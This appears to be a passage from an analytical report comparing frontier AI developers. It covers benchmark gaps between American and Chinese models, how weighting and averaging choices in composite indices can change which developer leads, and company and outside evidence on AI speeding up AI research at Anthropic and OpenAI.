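Anthropic's model also did better on AISI's simulated networks. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. This is weak evidence, because with so few runs, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's narrow tasks couldn't separate the two models, because both solved nearly all of the longest ones. The result for Mythos Preview came from a newer version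 than the one AISI first tested, so a developer's position in a domain can change without a new product.

### Why the gap is wider on private tests

On CAISI's two held-out tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 33 and 34 points behind GPT-5.5. On the other seven, the average gap was 9 points. In DeepSeek's own report, which uses benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro appears about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. On CAISI's tests, it was level with a model eight months old.

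One explanation is that developers optimise for public tests or that the questions have leaked into their training data. The results of the two software tests fit this explanation. DeepSeek was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 34 points behind on the private PortBench. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

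But American models show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 mini was 8 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 37 behind on PortBench, almost the same gaps as DeepSeek's. Opus 4.8 fell from first place to second, behind GPT-5.5, on the private test. Either these companies also tune their models to public benchmarks, or PortBench is harder and tests a somewhat different skill. We can't tell which from the table. A fair comparison would need public and private versions of one test, with questions of equal difficulty.

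The other explanation is that Chinese developers really are weaker in some domains. The strongest evidence is that both of CAISI's main cyber tests are public, and the gaps on them are as wide as on the private tests. DeepSeek's largest gap was on the capture-the-flag challenges. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have also come close to the American leaders in mathematics but stayed well behind in cyber. The mathematics gap is small partly because the tests are easy, but that can't explain why Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 in mathematics and lost to it in cyber.

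One plausible reason for a real difference is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The headline of The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 suggests this. The public versions of American models have filters against dangerous cyber work, so a developer that trained on their answers would probably gain more skill in mathematics than in building exploits. This is an inference about how distillation would work, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

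A developer can also deliberately limit a model's ability in one domain. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. If they are right, K3.1 Pro's cyber score understates what Moonshot can build.

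American models do not always lead on new, unseen tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports results from the Israeli firm A Security, which built web applications with 14 deliberate weaknesses each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses per run, equivalent to 13 of the 14, while Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, or 12. The American models tested came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic. A Security also gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate within its own four-agent system, which is much less demanding than planning an attack on a network. The result is good evidence that Chinese models can do this kind of work as well as several American ones, but it doesn't contradict the large gaps on ExploitBench and "The Last Ones".

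### An American agency as judge

CAISI has a conflict of interest when it grades a Chinese rival. According to its parent agency, NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan tasked it with collaborating with leading American developers. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek (NIST, 2025) also went beyond capability, counting how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, while Artificial Analysis's index shows it roughly constant.

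It is less clear which result the politics would favour, because a large gap makes American developers look better while a small one strengthens the case for acting against Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November 2026 report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In the same report, the committee listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies adopt Chinese models, and treated that adoption as a danger.

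CAISI took some precautions against careless or selective testing. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests that DeepSeek did well on. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check for errors. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's custom prompt on the mathematics tests, which raised the scores by 5–10%. However, CAISI still chose the benchmarks and decided how much each domain counted. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because its questions must stay private for the test to be useful.

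AISI's narrow tasks and CAISI's cyber tests both put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which supports both results, although the two agencies cooperate and are not fully independent. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that various evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones. The size of the overall gap is much less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that the gap could reach nine months if export controls and measures against distillation slow Chinese developers further.

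## How one overall figure can hide, create or reverse a lead

CAISI reduced nine test scores to one figure when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier. Any such figure requires a rule for combining scores, and different reasonable rules can produce different leaders.

### One set of scores, three leaders

Suppose three developers each take three tests, in coding, mathematics and multimodal work (tasks that mix text with images, audio or video). The table gives their scores, the plain mean, and the totals if one domain counts for half and the other two for a quarter each.

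| Developer | Coding | Maths | Multimodal | Plain mean | Half on coding | Half on maths | Half on multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 65.0 | 68.75 | 61.25 | 65.0 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 50 | 65.0 | 66.25 | 67.5 | 61.25 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 72 | 65.7 | 64.25 | 65.5 | 67.25 |

C has the highest unweighted mean, by two thirds of a point, despite having the lowest coding score of the three. If coding counts for half of the overall score, A comes first and C last. If maths counts for half, B comes first and A last.

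The plain mean also hides A's lead over B in coding. A is ahead of B by 10 points in coding and 15 in multimodal work but behind by 25 in maths, so the differences cancel and both have a mean of 65.

C's lead is fragile too. All three developers would tie if coding counted for 35.7% of the total, maths for 33.0% and multimodal work for 31.3%, which is close to a third each. With weights chosen at random, each developer would have about a one in three chance of coming first.

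Leaving a domain out of an index is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Without the multimodal test, B leads with 72.5, A has 65, and C drops from first place to last with 62.5.

### Counting wins instead of points

We could try to avoid weights by comparing developers in pairs and counting the domains each wins. A beats B in coding and multimodal work, B beats C in coding and maths, and C beats A in maths and multimodal work. Whichever developer we call the leader, another beats it in two of the three domains.

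Ranking points don't help either. If first place in a domain earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, every developer gets 3 points, because each comes first once, second once and last once. If C dropped out, A would lead B by two domains to one, even though neither A's nor B's results had changed.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule of this kind can avoid all such problems. His theorem is about voters who rank candidates, but it applies equally to domains in which developers have a ranking. Suppose we want a rule that takes the order of at least three developers in each domain and turns it into an overall order. Four requirements seem reasonable:

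- The rule always gives a complete order without circles, whatever the orders in the domains are.
- If one developer is ahead of another in every domain, it is ahead overall.
- The overall order of two developers depends only on which of them is ahead in each domain, and a third developer makes no difference.
- No single domain always decides the overall order by itself.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four requirements. Majority comparison fails the first, as the circle shows, and ranking points fail the third.

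An index that averages scores also gives up the third requirement, because it uses the size of each lead as well as its direction. If A improved from 50 to 60 in maths, it would still be last there, and the order in every domain would be the same. But its mean would rise to 68.3, which would move it from joint last place to first. The average does meet the other three requirements, and C's presence can't affect the order of A and B. However, the index has to set how much a point in one domain counts relative to a point in another. With equal weights, a point in coding counts exactly as much as a point in maths.

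Some real indices also have to convert between different units. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index includes AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that gives each model an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index, as much as a lead of 7.5 percentage points on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with a weight of 10%. There is no particular reason to think that these two leads are equally impressive. Elo ratings also shift as new models join the comparison, which again lets third parties influence the scores, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index.

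### Which kind of average

The plain (arithmetic) mean is one way to combine the three scores. The geometric mean multiplies them together and takes the cube root, and the worst-domain score keeps only the lowest.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Geometric mean | 63.8 | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| Worst-domain score | 50 | 50 | 60 |

The arithmetic mean shows how many tasks a model would complete if its work came equally from the three domains, so a strength in one domain fully makes up for an equal weakness in another.

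The geometric mean suits projects that need all three abilities. Suppose a project has one step from each domain, the steps succeed or fail independently, and the project fails if any step does. A would finish 26.0% of its projects, B 26.3% and C 28.1%. These figures are the products of the three scores, so they always produce the same ranking as the geometric mean.

The worst-domain score shows how poorly a model can perform for a user who can't choose which tasks come up. It is also the right measure when poor performance in one domain limits the whole job.

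C comes first by all three methods because its scores are the most even. The choice of method matters more for a very specialised developer. If developer D scored 95 in coding, 85 in maths and 20 in multimodal work, it would have the highest arithmetic mean of the four (66.7) but come last on the geometric mean (54.5) and the worst-domain score.

### What a point is worth

A test that has become too easy loses influence over the average even if its official weight stays the same. If the maths test were easier, so that each developer's odds of answering a question correctly were twenty times higher, the maths scores would rise to 95.2% for A, 98.4% for B and 97.4% for C under the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for the ECI. The largest gap in maths would shrink from 25 points to about 3. A would then lead overall with a mean of 80.1, with C at 76.5 and B at 72.8. Maths would still count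 for a third of the index, but A's last place in it would barely lower A's overall score relative to the others.

The same test results can produce a different order if they are averaged on a different scale. Statisticians often convert percentages to log odds, a scale on which going from 95% to 98% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 53%. C was first on ordinary percentages, but if we average the log odds of the original scores with equal weights and convert the result back to a percentage, A comes first with 66.1%, followed by C with 65.8% and B with 65.7%. Both scales are defensible, and the order within each domain is the same on both.

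Gregory Lewis makes a more general version of this argument in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Measuring how far one model is ahead of another requires a scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A test score is usually only loosely linked to the skill the test measures, and that skill is only loosely linked to what people care about. Loose links are enough to preserve order, so someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but they are not enough to show that the first person is 50% better. Occasionally the links are tight, as with a runner who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres and is about half as fast as a professional sprinter.

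Equal gaps in Elo ratings mean equal chances of winning, but not equal differences in anything else. The units of the ECI come from the assumed S-shaped curve, and Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data just as well. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. METR measures time horizons in minutes, but these may not be equal units of capability either. It estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes were equal units of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds implausible.

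Lewis mostly treats order as safe, which is reasonable within a single test. The log-odds calculation suggests that order is less safe on a composite index, because averaging across domains uses the distances between scores. If those distances depend partly on convention, so does first place, unless one developer leads in every domain.

The choice of tests can also favour some models. If the makers of an index add several hard coding tests, a model that is very good at coding will rise partly because the index now gives coding more weight. Lewis adds that there is no single correct way to weigh maths against verbal skill when measuring general ability.

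### The same models under different versions of an index

Artificial Analysis revised its index at least six times in 2026, and several revisions let us compare the same models before and after. In January, version 4.0 gave equal weight to four categories: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability. According to The Decoder, it replaced a maths contest, a coding test and a multiple-choice knowledge test with tests of factual knowledge across 40 topics, practical tasks from 44 occupations, and research problems in physics. The top score fell from 73 to 50, although no model had become worse.

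Under version 3.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tied for first place with 73, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 70, according to the news site Aigazine. Under version 4.0, GPT-5.2 led alone, with Opus 4.5 second and Gemini 3 Pro third. Google lost its share of the lead even though the models had not changed, but the three remained close.

The June revision had a larger effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed a test that no longer separated the leading models and gave more weight to agentic tasks, with three agentic tests now making up half of the index. The scores under version 4.0 come from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a copy of the ranking made on 31 May.

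| Model | Version 4.0 (31 May) | Version 4.1 (16 June) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 54 | 43 | −11 |

Anthropic stayed one point ahead of OpenAI, but Google went from 4 points behind the leader to 10. Anyone who compared the two rankings without knowing about the revision might have thought Google had fallen far behind in two weeks.

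In early September, Artificial Analysis added two tests of professional work in version 4.2 and removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second. Fable 5.1 led on one of the new tests, AA-Briefcase, but GPT-6 Astra led by 33.2% to 26.2% on the other, GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long documents. A few days later, version 4.3 upgraded one test and added another, and the two models tied at 53.

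The biggest change came with version 5 on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis based 60% of the index on tests with private questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, but that open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was not yet available to download. The best models that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader, as 杨 reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). 杨 attributes the wider gap to the private questions and the greater weight on agentic work, which fits CAISI's finding that Chinese models trail by more on held-out tests.

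An overall score can hide a good result in a single domain, as it does with FrontierCode 2.0, a new test that has the largest weight of any coding test in version 5. Its 132 tasks come from real open-source projects, and the grading reflects whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%, although Argon leads by 50 to 32 overall. The difference on FrontierCode is only about three tasks, so it doesn't prove that DeepSeek is ahead. But it suggests that DeepSeek is about level with Google on this kind of programming, despite trailing by 18 points overall.

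Saturated tests and leaked questions are good reasons to revise an index, and Artificial Analysis says it held back updates during the summer's major launches to keep its own stable. Still, first place often depends on a single point. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point in May, in June (among the models available to customers) and in late October. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that the next day Google said its new Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 59. None of the revisions above turned a clear leader into a runner-up, but they can easily create or remove a one-point lead.

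The index also omits some of the domains in which developers differ most. Version 5 consists mainly of English text, and Artificial Analysis reports visual reasoning, speech and mathematics separately. Google's lead in video and OpenAI's in maths therefore count for little or nothing in the total. For similar reasons, Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of model designs shows category scores next to the total. It gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 26, which combines 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general ability, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. Some of that spread reflects how hard the tests are, so it would need to be compared with a rival's profile. Raschka also warns that when scores differ between two versions of the index, the difference may come from the tests and not the models.

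### The combined frontier

The combined frontier is the best score in each domain, whichever developer holds it. In the example, it is 80 in coding (from A), 75 in maths (from B) and 72 in multimodal work (from C). Its mean is 75.7, ten points higher than any single developer's mean. A customer who could buy from all three developers and knew which domain each task belonged to would get that average.

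A customer could in principle do even better, because two models with different skills may fail on different questions within the same domain. A fails 20% of the coding tasks. If B solved half of those, a customer who always knew which model to ask would complete 90% of the coding tasks. Customers don't know this in advance, so the actual gain depends on how well a system can learn to choose between the models.

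The Japanese company Sakana AI sells a system that tries to do this. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions, both of which pass work to a pool of other companies' models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The basic version, Fugu, is a language model with a small added component that chooses one model for each input. Sakana AI ran every model in the pool several times on many questions with known answers, then trained Fugu to favour the model that did best on each. It then refined Fugu on longer coding tasks with an evolutionary method, which tries many small variations and keeps the most successful. Fugu-Ultra, the stronger and slower version, writes a plan of up to five steps, assigns each step to a model, and decides which earlier results that model receives.

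The table shows how both did against the three rivals' models. The combined frontier and the means are calculated from Sakana AI's scores.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Combined frontier | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 58.6 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 69.2 | 59.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 78.2 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
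| LiveCodeBench (coding contests) | 85.3 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding contests) | 88.4 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 41.4 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 49.8 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 84.1 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.6 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 56.1 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 60.1 | 58.7 |
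| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 20.6 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 74.3 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 94.8 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 93.6 |
| Plain mean | 70.5 | 70.2 | 67.5 | 72.8 | 71.9 | 74.4 |

Among the three rivals, GPT-5.5 leads on four tests, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lead on three each, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 tie on the last. Although the leads are split almost evenly, the combined frontier is only 2.3 points higher than the best single model, compared with ten in the made-up example. Part of the 2.3 points is probably chance, because taking the best of several noisy scores favours whichever model was lucky. If three models were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 2 points, the best of the three scores would be about 1.7 points too high on average.

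Fugu beats all three rivals on seven of the eleven tests, but its mean is about one point below the combined frontier. Its worst result is on SWE-Bench Pro, where it roughly matched GPT-5.5 but scored 10 points below Opus 4.8. Either it sent too many of these tasks to the wrong model, or Sakana AI's simple harness held it back. The rivals' scores mostly come from their own developers, who may have used better tools.

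Fugu-Ultra beats the best of the three models on seven tests, ties on one and loses on three, and its mean is 1.5 points above the combined frontier. As the table would suggest, it relied mostly on GPT-5.5 for Terminal-Bench and on Gemini for GPQA Diamond, and on Humanity's Last Exam it sent most maths questions to GPT-5.5 and most biology and chemistry questions to Gemini.

This is fairly good evidence that developers' strengths differ enough for a combination to beat any one of them, but weaker evidence about how much of the gain comes from mixing developers. Fugu-Ultra can call several models in turn on the same question, while each rival works alone, so some of the gain may come from extra effort and checking. A comparison with one model taking all five steps would help separate these effects. The figures are also Sakana AI's own, and the company has a commercial interest in them.

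The advantage nearly disappeared on a longer task. Sakana AI had each system run 123 experiments in a row to improve the training of a small language model, and repeated this three times. Fugu-Ultra's average error was 0.9774, and the best single model's was 0.9781. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs of the same system, so it could easily be chance, though Sakana AI describes the improvement as modest but consistent.

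A strong new model can also overtake a combination of older ones. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, compared Fugu-Ultra with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was not in Sakana AI's pool of models. Mythos scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, more than 6 points above Fugu-Ultra. Fugu-Ultra led by 0.5 to 1.7 points on three other tests, which covered science questions, charts and command-line work. So combining models may not reach the frontier in a domain if the leading developer there doesn't sell access to its best model.

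### Why a single figure can still be useful

Averaging reduces noise. If chance typically moves each score by 3 points, it moves the mean of eleven tests by only about 0.9. The worked example has three tests. With the same noise in each score, chance would typically move the difference between two developers' means by about 2.4 points, so C's lead of 0.7 would mean very little.

An overall score also gives a reasonable guess at how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken, since one general factor explains about half of the variation in Epoch AI's table of benchmark scores. Lewis accepts that placing models on a single scale is much better justified than the units of that scale. ECI scores and the models' ranks correlate at about 0.97, so replacing every score with a rank would leave the overall picture much the same. Artificial Analysis considers its index the most useful single comparison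 of language models available, but acknowledges that it may not apply to every use.

Real tables may also be more consistent than the worked example. In Sakana AI's table, GPT-5.5 beats Opus 4.8 on six tests and loses on four, and both beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on seven of the eleven tests. The wins do not form a circle, and counting them gives the same order as the mean.

Some overall leads survive large changes in how the tests are weighted, and others do not. Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of GPT-5.5 on four tests, but never by more than 3.2 points, while GPT-5.5 leads by up to 12.2 points elsewhere. Those four tests would have to make up about 71% of the total weight before Gemini came out ahead, so GPT-5.5 can fairly be called the stronger model on this set of tests without settling how to weight them. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 is much less secure. Their means differ by 0.3 points, and counting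 SWE-Bench Pro twice would put Opus 4.8 first.

A model with a large overall lead can still trail in many domains. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, it was nearly 5 points ahead of every other company's best model on Artificial Analysis's index, a wide margin for that index. According to Artificial Analysis, it had the highest score on five of the ten tests.

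## Coding and AI research: the domains that could widen a lead

The weights in an index usually reflect how customers use AI models, but developers have their own reason to care most about coding. They use their models to write the software and run the experiments behind the next models, so a lead in coding could grow into a lead in other domains.

### How a coding lead could compound

The argument has four steps:

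1. Researchers at a frontier developer spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and working out why they failed. A model that is better at this work makes them faster.
2. Faster research finds more ways each month to improve how the developer trains its models. Some of these let it reach the same ability with less computing power.
3. Many of these improvements have nothing to do with coding in particular. The next model is better in every domain, including those where the developer was behind.
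4. The next model is also better at coding, so the following round of research is faster still.

People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement, although some use the term only for AI that builds its successor with no human help.

A better video or chat model doesn't help anyone train its successor, but it can still help its developer widen a lead by bringing in revenue for chips and data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include this route in their economic model of AI progress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but they expect it to work more slowly than speeding up research directly.

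The third step is the most doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. A model could get much better at improving algorithms without improving much at anything else. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mostly in work a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. If so, a coding lead would spread to mathematics and puzzles well before it reached images or customer service. But they allow that a narrow system might discover something with broad effects, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples.

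To widen a lead, a developer's models must also speed up its research more than rivals' models speed up theirs. An equal speedup would make every developer progress faster but leave their order the same. Reed (2026) writes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the whole industry has converged on coding and AI research as its main targets, which makes it harder for one company to stay ahead there.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

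In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype "R&D Automation Index". The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two most important levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision.

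Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

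The underlying change may be smaller than the rise from 1% to 26% suggests. A task counts only once it reaches AL4, so if many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work across the threshold. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes.

The share of code written by AI is a simpler measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff,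 the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Anthropic also tests its models on work closer to research itself. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. The numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups in real training.

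In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's performance alone, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

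OpenAI's claim rests on different measures. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. It means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents that spent hours on a task and failed would presumably raise the figure too.

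OpenAI's agents still needed a lot of human help. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the text the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its computing power had also grown a great deal, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the agents.

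### An outside assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR investigated for 11 weeks, with access to Anthropic staff and to benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

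METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates, which came from interviews and informal Slack polls, can't be literally true of the company as a whole, which was progressing about twice as fast.

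Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the most important parts of the assessment, although METR could publish its main conclusions freely. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply from the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

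The estimate also depends heavily on the newest models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, traces how it rose within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later Anthropic document put it at about 1.7, and METR's figure of 1.9 includes further internal models. Looking only at released models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and that the trend otherwise did not change. METR's wider judgment is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

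### Who leads in automating research

Nobody outside the companies can tell from these figures whether Anthropic or OpenAI has automated more of its research. Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI reports hours of agent work and how often people had to step in. Each company produced its own figures, in different units. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

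Comparable figures should be possible, since both companies already use tools from Epoch AI. Anthropic uses Epoch's scale of automation, and OpenAI uses Epoch's list of six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. If both companies rated every phase on the same scale, and outsiders checked a sample of the ratings, the results would show which company was ahead in each phase.

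Public coding benchmarks are a poor measure of a lead in AI research. Claude's advantage in software engineering is modest and depends on the test, and the benchmarks cover mostly released models. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased, and three of them finished training between July and October. A developer could therefore have a large lead in AI research that no public leaderboard shows.

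Informed opinion has also changed quickly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says that in late 2025 and early 2026, insiders were close to a consensus that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. It describes the race between the two companies as now too close to call.

### Weak links in the chain of research

A model that is much better at coding may speed up research only a little, because research has other steps. Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI, with 50 spent writing code and running experiments and 50 spent deciding what to try and judging the results. If one developer's model makes the first half ten times faster but doesn't help with the second, the project takes 55 hours. If another developer's model makes both halves three times faster, it takes about 33 hours.

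| Model | Coding speed-up | Judgment speed-up | Hours per project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10 | 1 | 5 + 50 = 55 | 1.8 |
| Even | 3 | 3 | 16.7 + 16.7 = 33.3 | 3.0 |
| Specialist with twice the coding speed | 20 | 1 | 2.5 + 50 = 52.5 | 1.9 |
| Specialist with twice the judgment speed | 10 | 2 | 5 + 25 = 30 | 3.3 |

The specialist has a higher average speed-up (5.5 against 3) but finishes its projects later. Doubling its coding speed would save 2.5 hours, while doubling its speed at judgment would save 25. Even if coding took no time, projects would still take 50 hours, so faster coding alone could never raise the overall speed-up above 2.

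In this example, the same people do both steps. If one group does the first step and passes projects to another for the second, the slower group limits the overall pace. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The company responded in part with an automated reviewer.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises growth models by the economists Jones and Tonetti, in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but growth stays slow because tasks are poor substitutes for one another. For example, more code can't make up for a shortage of good judgment, so the tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest. Jones calls these slow tasks weak links.

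The effect depends on how much of the work requires judgment. If judgment took only 5 of the 100 hours, the specialist would finish in 14.5 hours and the even model would still take 33.3. The specialist is faster whenever judgment takes less than about 26% of the time. Anthropic estimates that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work, which would favour the specialist. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But Anthropic is the coding specialist, so it has some interest in this conclusion. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

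Anthropic's own data suggest that Claude's judgment is still a weakness. The company collected 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

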